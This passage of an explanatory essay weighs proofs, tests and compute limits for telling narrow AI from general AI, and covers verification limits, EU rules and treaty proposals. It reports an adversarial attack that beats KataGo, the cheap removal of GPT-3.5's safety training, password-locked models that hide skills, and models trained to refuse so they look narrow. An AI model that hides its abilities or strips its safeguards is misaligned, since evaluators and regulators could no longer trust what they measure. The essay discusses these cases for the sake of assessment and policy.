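However, the theorems depend on allowing sequences that take unimaginably long to compute, which is unrealistic. Legg also shows that one fixed and fairly simple predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute for all sufficiently large *n*, which covers anything a real computer is likely to produce. This predictor is too slow to be practical, since after 100 bits it would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to predict the next one. So the theorems don't establish how complex a practical general system must be. Legg adds that a similar argument works for computing time,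 which suggests that a predictor needs either more complexity or more computing time to learn a wider range of sequences.

### A flawed argument against verification

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to prove a limit on safety verification. He combines an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy into a single string *x*. He then shows that for any sound formal system, once *n* is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* is greater than *n*". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given level of complexity.

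The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that nobody can prove the claim about complexity. A verifier doesn't need to prove that claim, only that *x* complies.

Suppose the policy is that a delivery robot must not choose a speed above 6 kilometres an hour. The input is an hour of noisy video, which has enormous complexity, and the output is "4". A verifier can ignore the video and confirm that 4 is less than 6. It can do the same for every compliant case, however complex the video, so this one policy refutes the general conclusion.

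Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output instead, as several researchers have proposed for other reasons. But if a formal system couldn't prove that some output complied, there would be no proof in that system to attach, so the recommendation makes sense only if the supposed limit is not real.

### What the theorems leave open

Limits of this kind rule out a method that works for every possible system. Engineers need a proof only about the system they are building, and they can choose a design that makes the proof easy. As with the program that finds divisors, a few verified lines of code can enforce the robot's speed limit by reducing any speed above 6 to 6. This code works even if the controller is one of Legg's predictors whose power cannot be proved.

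Theorems about unprovable truths don't apply to the usual questions about a ReLU network with a fixed number of units. The units have finitely many on-off patterns, so an exact method would always reach an answer given enough time. For a network with 300 units, that could take longer than the age of the universe, but the ACAS Xu networks are that size, and programs now settle each problem within two minutes. Engineers' ability to prove a property of a particular network depends far more on the network's structure and the property than on any general limit.

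A speed limit refers only to the robot's output. Proving that the robot never injures anyone would also require a model of pedestrians, pavements and brakes, just as the proof about the power grid required a model of the grid.

### The gap between the model and the world

Even when a proof involves no model of the physical world, it can be correct and still not apply to the system as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round theirs. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer can't store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly. Ladner and colleagues had to change their competition's rules because of such discrepancies. They now run every supposed counterexample on a fixed software setup, but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the calculation.

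Software proofs also rest on a model of the hardware. The xv6 theorems assume that the proof checker is correct and that the researchers' description of the processor and its devices is accurate. In 2018 researchers disclosed a weakness called Spectre, in which processors leak secrets through how long certain operations take. A valid proof that a program keeps a secret could still miss this leak if its model of the processor left out timing.

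Andrew Dickson extends this objection to the physical world in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay. He argues that mathematical proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a physical system can only be as good as the model behind it. He doubts that anyone will soon have good enough models of the dangers people most want to prevent, such as an engineered virus, because these involve too many interacting parts and too many facts that nobody has measured.

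Nora Ammann of ARIA answered Dickson and other critics in 2025. She agreed that a guarantee is only relative to a model, but argued that the model just has to be accurate or cautious enough for its particular use. It doesn't have to describe everything, and engineers already depend on imperfect models when they build safety-critical systems.

A proof can allow for sensor errors if their size is bounded. Suppose an aircraft's sensors can misjudge the distance to another aircraft by up to 200 metres. A proof that assumes perfect sensors may not hold when the reading is wrong. Engineers can require the network's advice to be acceptable for every distance within 200 metres of the reading. This makes the proof harder and may show that the network does not meet the requirement, but a successful proof holds despite the errors.

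The method works only if somebody knows how large the errors can be. The makers of a distance sensor can measure that, and so can the operators of a power grid, at least roughly. Even for grids, people sometimes simplify, and the designers of the competition's power flow problems admit that the variations in demand they use don't exactly match physical laws. Nobody can put a reliable limit on what a new virus might do in a human body or how a crowd might react to a rumour, so Dickson's objection stands for such cases. Ammann's reply is a good defence of proofs about pumps, aircraft and grids, which are also the areas that suit narrow systems best.

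### How weak play beats a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free Go program, is a warning against relying on a narrow system's good performance instead of a proof. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human. Go has none of the problems Dickson describes, because the rules are a perfect model of the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The attacking program wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, though it is not generally good at Go. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses the whole ring at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and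 one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer during play.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but it rarely plays this way, so its training had hardly tested it on such positions. Its high average score therefore hid a weakness that people could exploit repeatedly. In a 2024 follow-up, researchers from the same group tested three defences, including extra training against the attack and a different type of network. New attackers trained against each defence still won most of their games.

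It is easy to prove that a Go program makes only legal moves, by adding a few lines of code that check each one. The more useful property, that the program never throws away a winning position, is out of reach. Proving it would mean reasoning about some 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and the rules alone give no quick way to tell which are won.

KataGo's narrowness limits the damage, since the worst it can do is lose a game. A narrow program that controls a power grid or chooses drug doses could have a similar weakness, and its narrowness would not make it safer at that job. Its developers would need either a proof of the property that matters or a simple, verified safeguard that takes over when the program is wrong.

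## How to tell a narrow system from a general one

KataGo is clearly narrow because it can only process Go positions. Other systems are harder to classify, and a government that wanted to restrict general AI would have to draw a line between the two. Three examples show which systems each way of drawing that line would restrict. Their sizes are the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train them.

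- A very large chess model, which took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. This one is imaginary.
- Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters. At the usual six operations per parameter per letter, that makes about 2.2 × 10²⁴.
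- A coding assistant, also imaginary. Its developer spent 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a general language model and another 10²⁴ on training it further to program.

### Counting domains

The most direct method is to test a system on many kinds of task. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten domains of ability, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as an AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human ability tests. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, and form the ten domains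 from the rest.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

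These scores are now mainly of historical interest, though the November 2026 paper on coevolution still used them. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to supply most of the missing points, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough (Khoja and Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025).

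The total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that can't retain new information can still score nine points for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of formula can greatly change the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because of its memory score.

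A bigger problem for drawing a boundary is that the test measures how close a system is to AGI, not how far it is from being narrow. GPT-4 scored only 27 but could attempt thousands of tasks. The chess model would score about zero, which seems right. Evo 2 would too, because none of the questions are in DNA, even though it works on genes from every branch of life. The test therefore can't distinguish a system that does one thing from one that is broad within one science. The coding assistant would probably score about as well as the model it came from, if it tried to answer.

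The test also covers only part of what makes a system general. It checks whether a system retains new information, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the test doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. A system could do well in all ten domains by practising each one separately.

### Skills that a system doesn't show

A system can have a skill and still score low on a test of it. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual IQ test on which leading models did worse than most people. When the models got the same puzzles as written descriptions, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. They could do the reasoning but had trouble interpreting the pictures.

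A developer can also make a model appear narrow by training it to refuse. The coding assistant might answer every question about medicine by saying that it only writes software. Such refusals are easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

Brief retraining is a useful test for hidden skills. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to translate French. A tester trains a copy of it on 100 French sentences with their translations, and does the same with a similar network that has never been trained on French. The copy begins to translate correctly, including words that weren't in the 100 sentences, while the other network still produces nonsense. The copy can't have learned those words from the examples, so the assistant must already have been able to translate them.

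In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested whether they could recover skills they had deliberately hidden in models. They had trained the models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the full skill without the password.

Retraining can also show that a skill is really missing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. In the experiments with removable modules, too, retraining restored knowledge of biology much faster after a standard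 erasure method than when that knowledge had never spread through the network.

The result is a matter of degree, because any large network can learn French with enough training. The tester therefore has to compare how quickly different networks learn it. A network that learns quickly may have had the skill all along, or it may have general-purpose machinery for picking up new skills. A regulator may not need to know which, because both are signs of generality.

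The chess model would probably learn French about as slowly as a new network. Evo 2 might learn to work with proteins quickly, because genes encode them, but there is little reason to expect it to know French. The coding assistant would regain its other skills almost at once if its developer had only taught it to refuse other tasks. The test requires access to the network's weights, and a tester who tries only French and medicine may miss a hidden ability to persuade.

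Buyers face the same difficulty without the means to run such tests. Relins and Birks (2026) warn in their preprint on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, that "tailored packaging" can make a tool built on a general model look purpose-built. This matters because the usual checks depend on the tool being narrow. If a program only decides whether two photographs show the same face, a police force can measure how often it is wrong, and for which groups of people. The force can't do that for a program that summarises witness statements in free text, because a summary can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true. Relins and Birks therefore classify a tool by the model inside it. This is a good rule for buyers, because changing the instructions can turn the summariser into a different tool.

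### Europe's definition

Laws need a line that companies can check for themselves. The European Union's AI Act puts special obligations on developers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That definition is too vague to apply directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rough criterion with two parts:

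1. The model took more than 10²³ operations to train.
2. It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The draft guidelines had set the first number at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The final figure is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The Commission included the second part because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

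A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines list examples of models that took 10²⁴ operations to train but fall outside the definition, including ones that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather.

The imaginary chess model is therefore clearly outside. Evo 2 isn't among the examples, but it is probably outside too, since DNA is a string of letters but not a language in the Commission's sense. The coding assistant is inside, because the guidelines count code as text and treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's development. Its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the law also presumes that it poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties such as testing for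 dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that did the extra training would take on a developer's obligations only if it used more than a third of the original computation. Here that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the coding run used only 10²⁴. The original developer would keep its obligations, so the law would still cover the general model after it was turned into a coding product.

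The exception for narrow models is harder to apply to a large model that learned nothing but programming. Its developer could argue that programming is one task, but software can be about payroll, shipping or medicine, and none of the Commission's examples is nearly as varied. A developer who had only suppressed a model's other skills might make the same argument, and a retraining test would be good evidence against it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

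### Limits on computation

The European criterion determines which developers have extra duties, whereas Aguirre's proposal would stop some systems from being built. It would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running a model at 10²⁰ operations a second, and it would require developers to report any training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. No system had reached the cap when he proposed it in March 2025.

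His accounting rules close some loopholes, which makes some narrow systems count as much bigger than they look. When a developer trains an existing model further, the total includes all the computation that went into the original. When a model learns from examples that another model produced, its total also includes the computation used to train that other model. AlphaProof's total would therefore include the training of Gemini, which translated its practice problems.

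Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and accepts that a cap this high probably wouldn't prevent AGI. He therefore adds requirements that depend on how many of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has. A system with all three would need official approval before training and a guaranteed limit on its risk before release. Its makers would also be liable for any harm it caused, even if they weren't careless. Narrow systems would be exempt from this strict liability if they had a fixed, limited set of tasks.

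Under his test, a system is strongly general if it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, and so does MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns games without being given the rules. AlphaFold doesn't qualify. Evo 2 is a borderline case. It was trained only to predict DNA and can also estimate whether a mutation is harmful, but everything it does is within biology.

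MIRI's limits are far lower. Its draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would work as follows:

- Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the training in advance, and developers could use only methods from an approved list.
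- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.
- Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these numbers. Other treaty proposals set limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), so there is little agreement on where danger begins.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They also want to restrict research, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, about 1.2 × 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ do now.

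The treaty treats narrow systems as exceptions. Its technical body could authorise "carveouts", even above 10²⁴ operations, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States or China could veto these carveouts. In another version of the treaty, *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, exceptions need a two-thirds vote. Many narrow systems wouldn't need an exception. By Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4, AlphaFold, for example, took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, below even the strictest of these limits.

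If each set of rules had been in force before anyone trained the three systems, the results would have been very different:

| System | European guidelines | Aguirre | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model | not general-purpose | allowed | illegal without an exception |
| Evo 2 | probably not general-purpose | allowed, perhaps with a safety review before release | illegal without an exception |
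| Coding assistant | general-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | must report its computation; needs approval if it can also act alone | illegal |

The chess model is harmless but exceeds the treaty's limits, which is a drawback of using a number that inspectors can check. Scher and colleagues would even have the law assume that anyone who trained it without permission was trying to create superintelligence. Aguirre's cap, by contrast, is too loose to restrain the coding assistant, which used about a twentieth of what he would allow. Only his other rules would restrain it, and those depend on judging how general and autonomous it is.

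### Narrow but dangerous

All these methods try to measure generality, or use computation as a proxy for it, but a narrow system can be dangerous too. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "pandemic AI", which could design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Such a system wouldn't need to know any history or be able to hold a conversation.

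The kind of biological design model that proposes a better enzyme or gene therapy could, in principle, also help someone make a virus more harmful. In 2025 scientists used genome models to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. Viruses like these might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't, but the experiment also shows that a system can design a working virus without any of the breadth of a chatbot.

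Because of this risk, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues tested that safeguard in 2025 by retraining a version of the model on some of the missing data. The retrained model regained part of the ability but still performed weakly. The safeguard is worth having, but it can't be the only one, especially because anyone can download the model.

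Making a working weapon from a design also takes skill, equipment and materials. A general model may add more to the danger at that stage, by explaining laboratory work to someone who lacks the training. The worst case may be a general assistant operating a specialised design model for a user who understands neither.

Evo 2 would score about zero on a breadth test and probably wouldn't meet the European criterion. MIRI's treaty would cover it, but mainly because of its size. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters took only about 10²³ operations to train, so the treaty would have allowed it with the inspectors' approval. Its developers might also have asked for an exception for medical technology, and somebody would then have had to judge whether the biology was safe, which can't be determined by counting operations. Governments need separate rules for such models, based on what the models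 can design, who can use them, and which companies will turn a design into real DNA.
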